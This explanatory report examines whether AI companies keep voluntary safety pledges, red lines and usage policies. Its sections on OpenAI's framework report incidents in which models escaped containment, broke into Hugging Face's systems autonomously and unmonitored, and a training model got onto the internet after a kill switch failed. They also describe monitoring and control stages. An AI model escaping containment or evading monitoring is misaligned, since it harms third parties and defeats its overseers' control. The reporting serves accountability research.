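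The evidence came from former insiders. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn then reported in *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests and that the team never came close to receiving 20 per cent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it, but gave no figures. OpenAI could have made up the difference later, or given the computing power to other researchers working on the same problem. The accounts make a breach likely, but confirming it would require the company's allocation records.

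AI companies were slow to give governments early access to their models. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test new models before release. *Politico* reported the following April that only Google DeepMind had given Britain's AI Safety Institute anything close to this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told *Politico* that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Later that year, the British and American institutes did test an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results. The agreement did not specify when governments would get access or how much, so it is hard to say whether the companies had broken it by the spring of 2024 or were merely late.

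A promise to publish a document is much easier to judge. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to be open about how they carried them out. Four more companies signed later, making twenty, but METR counted only twelve published frameworks in December 2025. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and did not finish it until August 2025. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai, which had signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, had still not published a framework, and it urged Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one.

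Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their weights openly, because their customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. This may be a fair complaint about the grade, but it is a less persuasive reason for not publishing a framework, since Mistral already released models this way when it signed.

Companies have also published reports on individual models late or not at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. It said that because the release was experimental, it had planned to publish the report when the model became generally available. General release came in June, so the report was early by that standard. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.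 Google said it was honouring them.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model, the industry's term for the most advanced systems. In each case, the dispute was over how the company had classified its own product, using the terms "experimental" or "frontier". Everyone agreed on what the company had published and when.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

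On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the first seven companies to sign in 2023, are not on the list. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

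1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

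None of the accord's four points sets a limit on how dangerous a model can be, just as the chemical industry's certification scheme set no limit on emissions.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta presented it as a start, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said innovation and safety did not conflict. Both had just signed it, so their praise is weak evidence. A more independent defence came from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The signatories also accepted that turning the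 measures into law might eventually make sense.

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center rejected the whole approach, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, supports outside assessment but objects that the accord never defines who may carry it out or what independence requires. One developer could hire a demanding assessor and another could hire the firm that designed its controls, and both could say they had kept the promise. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the accord is only two pages long, so anyone can check whether it defines these terms.

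The September text contained no dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the six companies had agreed to (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

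None of these deadlines had passed by early December, so the companies had neither kept nor broken their promises. The public can see whether each company has announced a timetable, but will learn about the internal teams and standards only if the companies choose to describe them. A company that fails to hold the board meeting can still say that it aimed to.

More pledges followed within days. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse reported on 4 December that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. The principles commit the signatories to a "human-centred approach" to AI. Anyone scoring the companies on that would first have to decide what it means, as Wang and colleagues did with the 2023 text.

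### From visible promises to hidden ones

Companies that neglect the pledges outsiders can check do not necessarily do worse on the ones they can't, although they have an incentive to, because a hidden breach is less likely to have consequences for them. Many of the failures described above were failures to publish something, and a company can neglect publication while still taking the substance of a pledge seriously. It has strong reasons of its own to protect its weights, for instance, since a thief who copied them would have its most valuable product. Responsible Care may have reduced accidents at chemical plants because companies there also had their own reasons to prevent them, even though it did not measurably reduce pollution.

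The failures that become known are also a biased sample. The public learned what happened to OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge because people left the company unhappy. If the team had received everything it was promised, reporters would have had no story, and outsiders would probably still not know whether OpenAI had kept the pledge.

A good record on promises that outsiders can check is no safer as a guide to the rest. A purely selfish firm that would gain 10 by breaking a promise and lose 50 if caught keeps its word when the chance of detection is 80 per cent and breaks it when the chance is 5 per cent. That firm could therefore keep every promise that outsiders can check and break all the others. Companies also help decide which of their promises outsiders can check, and they are more likely to publish evidence that makes them look good.

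A better test would use promises that were hidden when the company made them and came to light for reasons unrelated to whether it had kept them. For example, a court might order a company to hand over its records in an unrelated case, or inspectors might choose promises to check at random. With enough of these cases, researchers could see whether companies that kept their public promises also kept their hidden ones. The 20 per cent pledge was hidden and then partly came to light, but it is only one case, and it came to light because something had gone wrong.

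In the public record, companies often interpreted loosely worded promises in their own favor. For example, bounties excluded jailbreaks, and a public release counted as experimental. Outsiders could object because they could see the bounty's rules and the release date. If a company interprets a promise that outsiders can't check in the same way, it will face no such objection, and it may sincerely believe that it has kept its word.

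## Do companies' internal red lines hold when a model reaches them?

When developers first published red lines in 2023, none of their models was close to crossing one. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached the highest level in its safety framework. Six months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause.

### From threshold to halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI is concerned about harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind of ability has a "High" threshold, which blocks release until safeguards are adequate, and a "Critical" one. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and must "halt further development" until it has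 specified safeguards and security controls that would be adequate.

The table follows a model through the process. The Safety Advisory Group is a panel of OpenAI's own leaders.

| Step | What happens | Who decides | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | OpenAI describes an ability that would create a new level of danger | OpenAI; the Safety Advisory Group approves the reasoning about risks | The published text |
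| Scope | Staff work out whether the framework covers a particular model | The advisory group, in unclear cases | Usually nothing, if the model stays inside the company |
| Test | Staff run automated tests and sometimes commission deeper studies by experts | OpenAI's staff; the advisory group can ask for more | A summary, after a major release |
| Judgement | The advisory group weighs the results and other evidence | The advisory group | The conclusion and some of the reasons |
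| Safeguards | Staff report on the protections and the risk that remains | The advisory group recommends | A summary, if the model is above High |
| Release or halt | OpenAI goes ahead, adds protections or stops | OpenAI's leadership, with oversight by a committee of the board | The release, or a halt if OpenAI announces one |

OpenAI can complete all six steps without involving an outsider. It promises to work with independent testers if it decides a model needs deeper testing and suitable testers are available. Staff have somewhat better access than the public, since any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and report a suspected violation.

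OpenAI's staff choose in advance the automated test scores that would suggest a model has crossed a threshold, but the advisory group then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. This is sensible, since a model may score well because it saw the answers in training, or badly because the testers did not bring out its full abilities. The company treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what the model can do. But an outsider who knew every score would still not know what the group would decide.

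Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company has stopped training a dangerous model or is between releases.

### A dispute about one condition

The first public argument of 2026 over OpenAI's framework was about High, the lower threshold. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity. The framework's safeguards for that level include protection against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. This protection applies when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale.

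Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that safety experts accused OpenAI of skipping the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when strong hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI's legal compliance was at stake as well as its reputation, because California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

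OpenAI's published framework lists risks in one column of a table and the required safeguards in the next. The words "in conjunction with" are in the risk column, where OpenAI explains that an autonomous model able to get around monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. The safeguards column contains no such condition, so the critics have the better case on the literal wording.

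OpenAI's reading does have some basis. The safeguard exists because of the risk in the neighbouring column, and a model that cannot act alone for long is unlikely to create that risk. A separate table also links long-range autonomy to a report on misalignment safeguards. But OpenAI lists long-range autonomy as a subject for further research and sets no threshold for it, so the company excused itself by saying its model lacked an ability it had not said how it would measure.

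Both sides accepted that the model was High but disagreed about what followed from that. Rewriting one sentence would have prevented the dispute, but outsiders still would not have known which protections OpenAI was using internally.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High and had just released. The other was a more capable, unreleased research model.

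OpenAI defines a model's hacking ability as Critical if, without human help, the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Several experts told Nolan that the models seemed to meet this standard. The founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, thought a plain reading of the text supported that view. But he said the standard might not have been met, because it was unclear whether the flaws the models had exploited covered every level of severity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the breach did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

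OpenAI did not answer directly. It told Nolan that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish what it learned. It later said that a different model, Astra, was the first it had designated Critical. This implies that it had never put the research model in that category, even though that model had taken part in an actual attack.

The breach also weakened the defence OpenAI gave in February. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, which looks like long-range autonomy. If it was, OpenAI was required to apply the misalignment safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

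*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. A red line fails in the same way if the company misjudges which models to test, even if everyone acts in good faith.

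METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later published their own reports on the incident. Whether OpenAI should have declared the research model Critical, and so halted its development, remains open to interpretation. Critics can cite what the model did to argue that it should have, and OpenAI can reply that this fell short of the words "all severity levels" and "many" in the definition of Critical.

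### Astra and the summer pauses

The same threshold came up again two weeks after that argument. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that the company had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. OpenAI tightened security, extended its monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, and paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

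OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave more details. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI said its new monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. It also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework and involve outside organisations.

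OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra was Critical after all and that the safeguards were already good enough for release. Astra was on sale by 11 September, though at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

The case that the red line worked is fairly strong. OpenAI acted when it could not rule out the danger, without waiting for proof, and explicitly tied its strictest security rules to the finding that Astra might be Critical. Delaying a flagship model is expensive. Restricting its most advanced features is too, because OpenAI saw sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). The threshold therefore seems to have changed what OpenAI did.

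A reader of OpenAI's framework would expect a halt, but OpenAI slowed work on Astra and moved it to more secure systems without ever stopping entirely. OpenAI can defend this on the wording, because the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI writes that specification itself, so it can shorten the halt by writing it sooner. In 2025 OpenAI had said that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it began the rewrite only after it faced the question of whether Astra was Critical.

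The timing makes it harder to tell whether OpenAI's red line caused the two-week pause. The pause came after the Hugging Face breach, when politicians were already demanding explanations and OpenAI had an obvious security problem to fix. A company with no red line might have stopped for the same reasons. The extra restrictions on Astra are better evidence that the red line had an effect, because OpenAI says Astra took no part in the breach.

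Much of this account relies on OpenAI's own statements. Outsiders can confirm what it announced, when Astra came out and which features ordinary customers could use, but not that training stopped for two weeks, which runs were on hold or how much the delay cost. OpenAI probably did not invent the whole pause, since many employees would have known, but an exaggeration of how much work stopped would be easier to hide.

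The evidence that Astra was safe enough also comes from OpenAI. The company reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to trick it, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face breach, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. These are large improvements, if the tests resemble real use. But the framework sets no minimum refusal rate, so an outsider could not have concluded from any result that OpenAI had to keep waiting.

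### The September pause and the current rules

On 20 September, a model in training got onto the internet from an environment that should have been closed. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two more barriers.

This pause shows that OpenAI will stop work after noticing a failure, but most companies would do something similar after a serious accident. A red line is supposed to take effect before anything goes wrong, and no capability threshold triggered this pause.

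OpenAI says its monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. Staff ended the run about two and a half hours after that. In August OpenAI had said it expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was in that class, they missed the deadline by about two hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that a kill switch had failed. The public can check the response against the deadline only because OpenAI published the timings, and the fact that it released unflattering figures makes the rest of its account somewhat easier to believe.

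OpenAI set out its present approach on 18 November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. As the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes it, a model now passes through three stages:

- **Research.** OpenAI trains and tests the model without internet access and relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. A central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.
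- **Internal deployment.** Staff use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour at this stage, and still monitors all of its use.
- **External deployment.** Customers get access. OpenAI publishes its test results, and outside testers examine the most capable models first.

A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or decide against release. This improves on the 2025 framework in one important way, by giving much more attention to what can happen before release, which is when Hugging Face was harmed.

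The people who decide are largely the same. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and the board's safety committee oversees them. It is less clear who prepares the evidence. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that the leaders responsible for each type of risk reported to its head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for biological and cyber risks. They may understand the models better than a separate department would, but they also work alongside the people who want to release the models.

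OpenAI's more ambitious idea is to require a written safety argument before each major training run continues. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so the idea is not yet a red line.

### The advantage of not finding out

A company that judges whether its own model has crossed a red line has a reason to test badly. Suppose it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the model has crossed the line, and a halt would cost it 100. A thorough test would always reveal a crossing, while a weak test would reveal it half the time. The company therefore expects to lose 40 with the thorough test and 20 with the weak one.

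With the weak test, the company would go ahead with a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time. Suppose that accidents, lawsuits and lost trust would then cost it 50 on average. This adds 10 to the expected cost of the weak test, for a total of 30, which is still cheaper than the thorough test. The company prefers the thorough test only if its own loss from going ahead would be more than 100. Most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people, so the company's loss could be much smaller than the world's.

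The public hears the same announcement after either test. If the company reports that the model has not crossed the line, this is certainly true after the thorough test. After the weak test, there is still a 25 per cent chance that the model has crossed it, because the test missed a crossing in 20 of every 80 cases in which the company makes this announcement.

A red line can fail to hold without anyone rigging the process. Testers can give a model a day or a week on a problem, and better or worse tools. Managers can decide that an internal model is outside the framework. When a result is borderline, the advisory group can ask for more research while development continues. Each choice may be defensible, but the company benefits when they all favor continued development.

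A rule that puts the burden of proof on the company reduces this advantage. If the company must act whenever it cannot rule out a crossing, a weak test no longer helps, because it rules out very little. This is why OpenAI's wording on 7 August counts in its favour. Its framework did not clearly oblige it to restrict Astra on suspicion alone, though it said that models "forecasted to reach" Critical needed additional protection. The company still decides what it has ruled out, but it has to defend a stronger claim.

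A company may also gain publicity by announcing that a model has crossed a line, and sceptics said this of Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview. In Astra's case, the label "Critical" came with a delay of a few weeks and some limits on access. It is easier for a company to admit that a model has crossed a line when the consequences are that mild. OpenAI's conduct in August is therefore weaker evidence of what it would do if a threshold required it to stop for a year.

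### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had gone further than most companies in making its red lines sound firm. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", borrowed from the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models reached a level before the safeguards for that level were ready. Many readers took this to mean that it would stop even if its competitors did not.

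Anthropic's policy had an escape clause from the beginning. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in the October 2024 version said Anthropic might also lower its requirements in a much more ordinary situation, when another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

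The policy affected at least one release. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections were ready in time, so Anthropic did not have to choose between keeping its promise and releasing the model.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, dated 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it believes the whole industry should do, and many of the most demanding safeguards appear only in its recommendations for the industry. It has also promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It may still delay development, but mainly if it is ahead of its rivals and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.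 A revision in April clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but any company can do that, and it gives outsiders no commitment to hold Anthropic to.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the rewriting, defended the change in an essay published the same day. He pointed out that the old policy had always allowed revision, including when other developers did not follow similar rules. He conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. He argued that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work, and that a pause by one careful developer would do little good if the others carried on.

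The argument about distortion is worth taking seriously because it follows from the incentives described above. If crossing a red line means a ruinous halt, everyone in the company has a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. A milder consequence may lead to more honest reports. Regular risk reports could then be worth more to the public than a drastic promise that the company would find a way to avoid.

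Critics reply that the promise was meant to hold under competitive pressure, because a company doesn't need a commitment to pause when pausing is easy. Anthropic's reputation for restraint had helped it recruit staff and argue for its approach in public, and it withdrew the promise as its models were approaching the levels at which the promise might have mattered. On this view, Anthropic has lost the trust that the promise earned, and people should trust its new roadmap less.

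The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, reached a mixed verdict on the new version. Outsiders get more information about Anthropic's models than before, but the company has given up some of its duty to act on it.

Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on what it promised. It revised the policy openly, as the policy allowed, and did not secretly continue past a red line. But anyone who relied on Anthropic to stop unilaterally lost that protection and had no say in the decision.

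### Clauses about competitors

Other developers' frameworks account for rivals in different ways. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to reduce its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

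Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was looser, stating that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It did not specify how many had to do so, or whether Google DeepMind would tell the public if it decided too few had.

Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" certain catastrophes and Meta could not reduce the risk. If a rival's model already gave criminals the same help, the help from Meta's model would no longer be unique, and the duty to stop might never arise. Meta would not need to invoke an exception or announce anything.

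OpenAI's version is the easiest to monitor because it requires a public statement, but it still depends on a comparison that outsiders cannot make. OpenAI would need to know what happens inside a competitor to show that the competitor lacks comparable safeguards, and it would have to disclose its own internal practices to show that its safeguards are stronger.

All these clauses about rivals have a reasonable justification. If a dangerous ability is already available to everyone, one company's restraint may protect nobody and only send customers to a less careful firm. This argument is stronger for safeguards against criminal customers than for those that keep a model under its developer's control, including during development. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI, and better isolation would have prevented this whatever OpenAI's competitors were doing.

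Safety promises defined relative to competitors make the least careful developer more important. Suppose several companies each promise to stay somewhat safer than the worst of their competitors. If a new firm releases an equally capable model with almost no safeguards, all of them may lower their standards without breaking their promises.

### Offers to pause together

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was describing a pause as something for the industry to do jointly. In early September, at a staff meeting, Sam Altman raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The following month, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for "pacing the frontier" through collective action by developers, together with government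 measures to change incentives and make monitoring easier.

A more detailed proposal came at the end of November. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a post by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes a series of agreed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The first check would test how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify where the limit would be or how a developer would pass.

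Each company may prefer a joint pause to a race but still refuse to stop alone, because it would fall behind without making anyone much safer. If that is the obstacle, a promise to pause provided the others do too is more sincere than an unconditional promise the company expects to break.

A company gives up very little by making a commitment that applies only if its rivals agree to it too. If it expects them to refuse, it can make the commitment and carry on as before. Even if every company means it, the condition may never be met. If six developers each have an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, and they decide independently, all six will agree only about 26 per cent of the time.

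OpenAI's record is some evidence against the claim that a developer cannot stop alone. In 2026 it paused some of its most important training twice on its own, once for about two weeks and once for eleven days, and it says this hurt its competitive position. This suggests that companies can keep short, specific promises to stop without an agreement among all their rivals. It doesn't refute the argument for coordination, because a company that accepts a pause of this length on its own might not survive one that lasts a year.

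For a longer pause, each company would need to know that the others had stopped. A competitor could announce a halt and continue training in a data centre that nobody else could inspect, and the honest companies would fall behind without knowing it. Researchers have proposed technical checks on computer chips to verify that training has stopped. Without a check of this kind, a company that promises to pause when its rivals verifiably pause has set a condition that nobody can yet meet.

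## Can a developer tell whether customers obey its usage policy?

A usage policy limits what customers do, which is harder for a developer to check than whether it has kept to a red line in its own safety framework. The developer's staff at least know whether they ran a test or stopped a training run. But if Anthropic promises that nobody will use its model Claude for mass surveillance, the promise is about people in other organisations, and Anthropic may know little more about their conduct than the public does.

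### Who runs the model and who keeps the records

A developer's view of its customers depends mainly on whose computers run the model and who can read the records.

| Arrangement | What the developer can observe | What its assurance rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Its own consumer service | Requests, answers and account details | Its own monitoring |
| Business customers whose data it does not keep | Requests as they pass through, and the amount of use | Automatic checks at that moment, and the customer's contract |
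| Another company's cloud | Often only billing totals and whatever the cloud company passes on | The cloud company's monitoring, and two sets of contracts |
| A classified network | Little or nothing, unless the government grants access | The customer's word |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing after the download | The licence, and whatever users reveal |

On its own consumer service, a developer can run classifiers, smaller programs that flag requests and answers that seem to break the rules. Staff can then read the flagged conversations, look for patterns over several weeks and close the account. This catches some serious abuse. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had shut down cyberattacks sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party that tried to misuse Claude. Nobody knows what share of abuse such monitoring catches.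 A user can lie about the purpose of a request, split a forbidden job into harmless pieces, or spread it over several accounts and rival models.

When the customer is a business, such as a hospital with its own app, the developer may see requests without knowing who typed them or why. Some business customers also have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which the developer does not store their requests. The developer can still check each request as it arrives and record that something looked wrong. But if it learns in June that a customer may have been breaking the rules since March, it has no old conversations to search.

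Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to other developers' models from their own data centres. The cloud company usually holds the usage records, so the developer depends on it to notice and report violations. The cloud company may be reluctant to report a customer that also rents its storage and servers.

In all five arrangements, the developer can train the model to refuse forbidden requests, and the refusals work even where nobody is watching. But the user controls what information the model receives. An analyst can ask it to merge two lists of phone locations without mentioning that the phones belong to Americans. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing.

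### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Claude had been running on American classified networks since June 2024, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei defines as weapons that select and attack targets without any human involvement. He did not object to partly autonomous weapons or to lawful foreign intelligence.

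In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told it to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to a later court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). This would have removed a real restriction on surveillance, because some surveillance is legal. Amodei pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life.

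The Pentagon presented the dispute as one about who controls military operations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, calling the demand a "common-sense request" that would stop Anthropic from jeopardising critical missions. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions, but he would not give up the two exceptions.

On 3 January American special forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Scientific American, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had used Claude through Palantir, a defence contractor. An Anthropic executive then asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, and a Pentagon memorandum later cited this conversation as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei wrote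 that the company had never objected to a particular operation. Whatever was said, a developer that cannot see the records has to ask whether customers are following its rules, and the Pentagon took a question as a reason to distrust the company.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", and it refused the day before. On the 27th President Trump ordered the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products. Shortly afterwards Hegseth announced he would designate the company a "supply-chain risk", as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports. He made the formal decision on 3 March, and his department ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

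Anthropic sued, and the government argued that the company might switch Claude off, or send it a harmful update, during a war. In response, Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, wrote in a March court filing that the company could not log in to the Pentagon's systems, read what military users typed or disable the model. It could supply updates only if the government and its cloud provider approved them, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026).

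A 96-page filing in April addressed the same issue before the appeals court in Washington. Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* reports that Anthropic denied being able to manipulate Claude once it was on a classified network. Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* reports that the company also said it had no visibility into the deployed model.

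Anthropic had a strong interest in making this claim, but it is believable because the Pentagon and its cloud provider would know if it were false, and a company caught lying to a court in its own lawsuit would probably lose the case. If the filings are accurate, Anthropic could not have detected a violation of either exception on those networks. When it said in February that "to the best of our knowledge" the exceptions had not affected a single mission, it was relying on what the Pentagon had chosen to tell it.

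### The Minab school

On 28 February, the first day of the American war with Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon was then using Maven, a targeting system built by Palantir that relied on Claude and other AI tools to suggest places to strike. When Bloomberg asked Amodei in June whether Claude had played a role, he replied that "we don't know exactly how these models were used", according to *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026). He also said he thought Anthropic's principle had been obeyed, because "a human makes the final decision".

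The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) slightly overstates the problem when it objects that Amodei could not know whether the military had followed the rule without knowing how it had used the model. The rule forbids weapons that choose and attack targets with nobody involved, so a strike ordered by an officer complied with it whether Claude had suggested the target, summarised a report about it or done nothing at all. Amodei needed to know only that a person had made the decision, but nothing in the interview suggests that he had learned this from Anthropic's own records.

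Amodei's conclusion may well be right. The military describes Maven as a tool that helps its personnel make decisions, and David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. But Petraeus, like Amodei, was stating a belief. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that a Pentagon inquiry, still unpublished, had left the role of AI unresolved. Amodei had good grounds for saying that he knew of no violation, but his statement that the principle "was obeyed here" went further, even with "I think" in front of it.

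Anthropic's policy never prohibited AI-assisted targeting, so permitting it did not break a promise. Amodei had also said openly that he wanted the American military to be more effective. Defenders of Anthropic can use these facts to answer the charge of hypocrisy fairly well. But anyone who took the ban on autonomous weapons to mean that Claude would stay out of decisions about whom to kill was relying on a promise Anthropic had not made.

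The rule also does not specify how careful the human's review must be. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute warned that targeting could become so fast that human approval amounts to a "rubber stamp". American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or one every 86 seconds. That pace alone does not show that the reviews were careless, because many people can work at once and planners may have chosen some targets beforehand. Reviewing each target for half an hour would take 500 hours, which 21 posts staffed around the clock could cover in a day. The public does not know how many reviewers there were or how long they spent.

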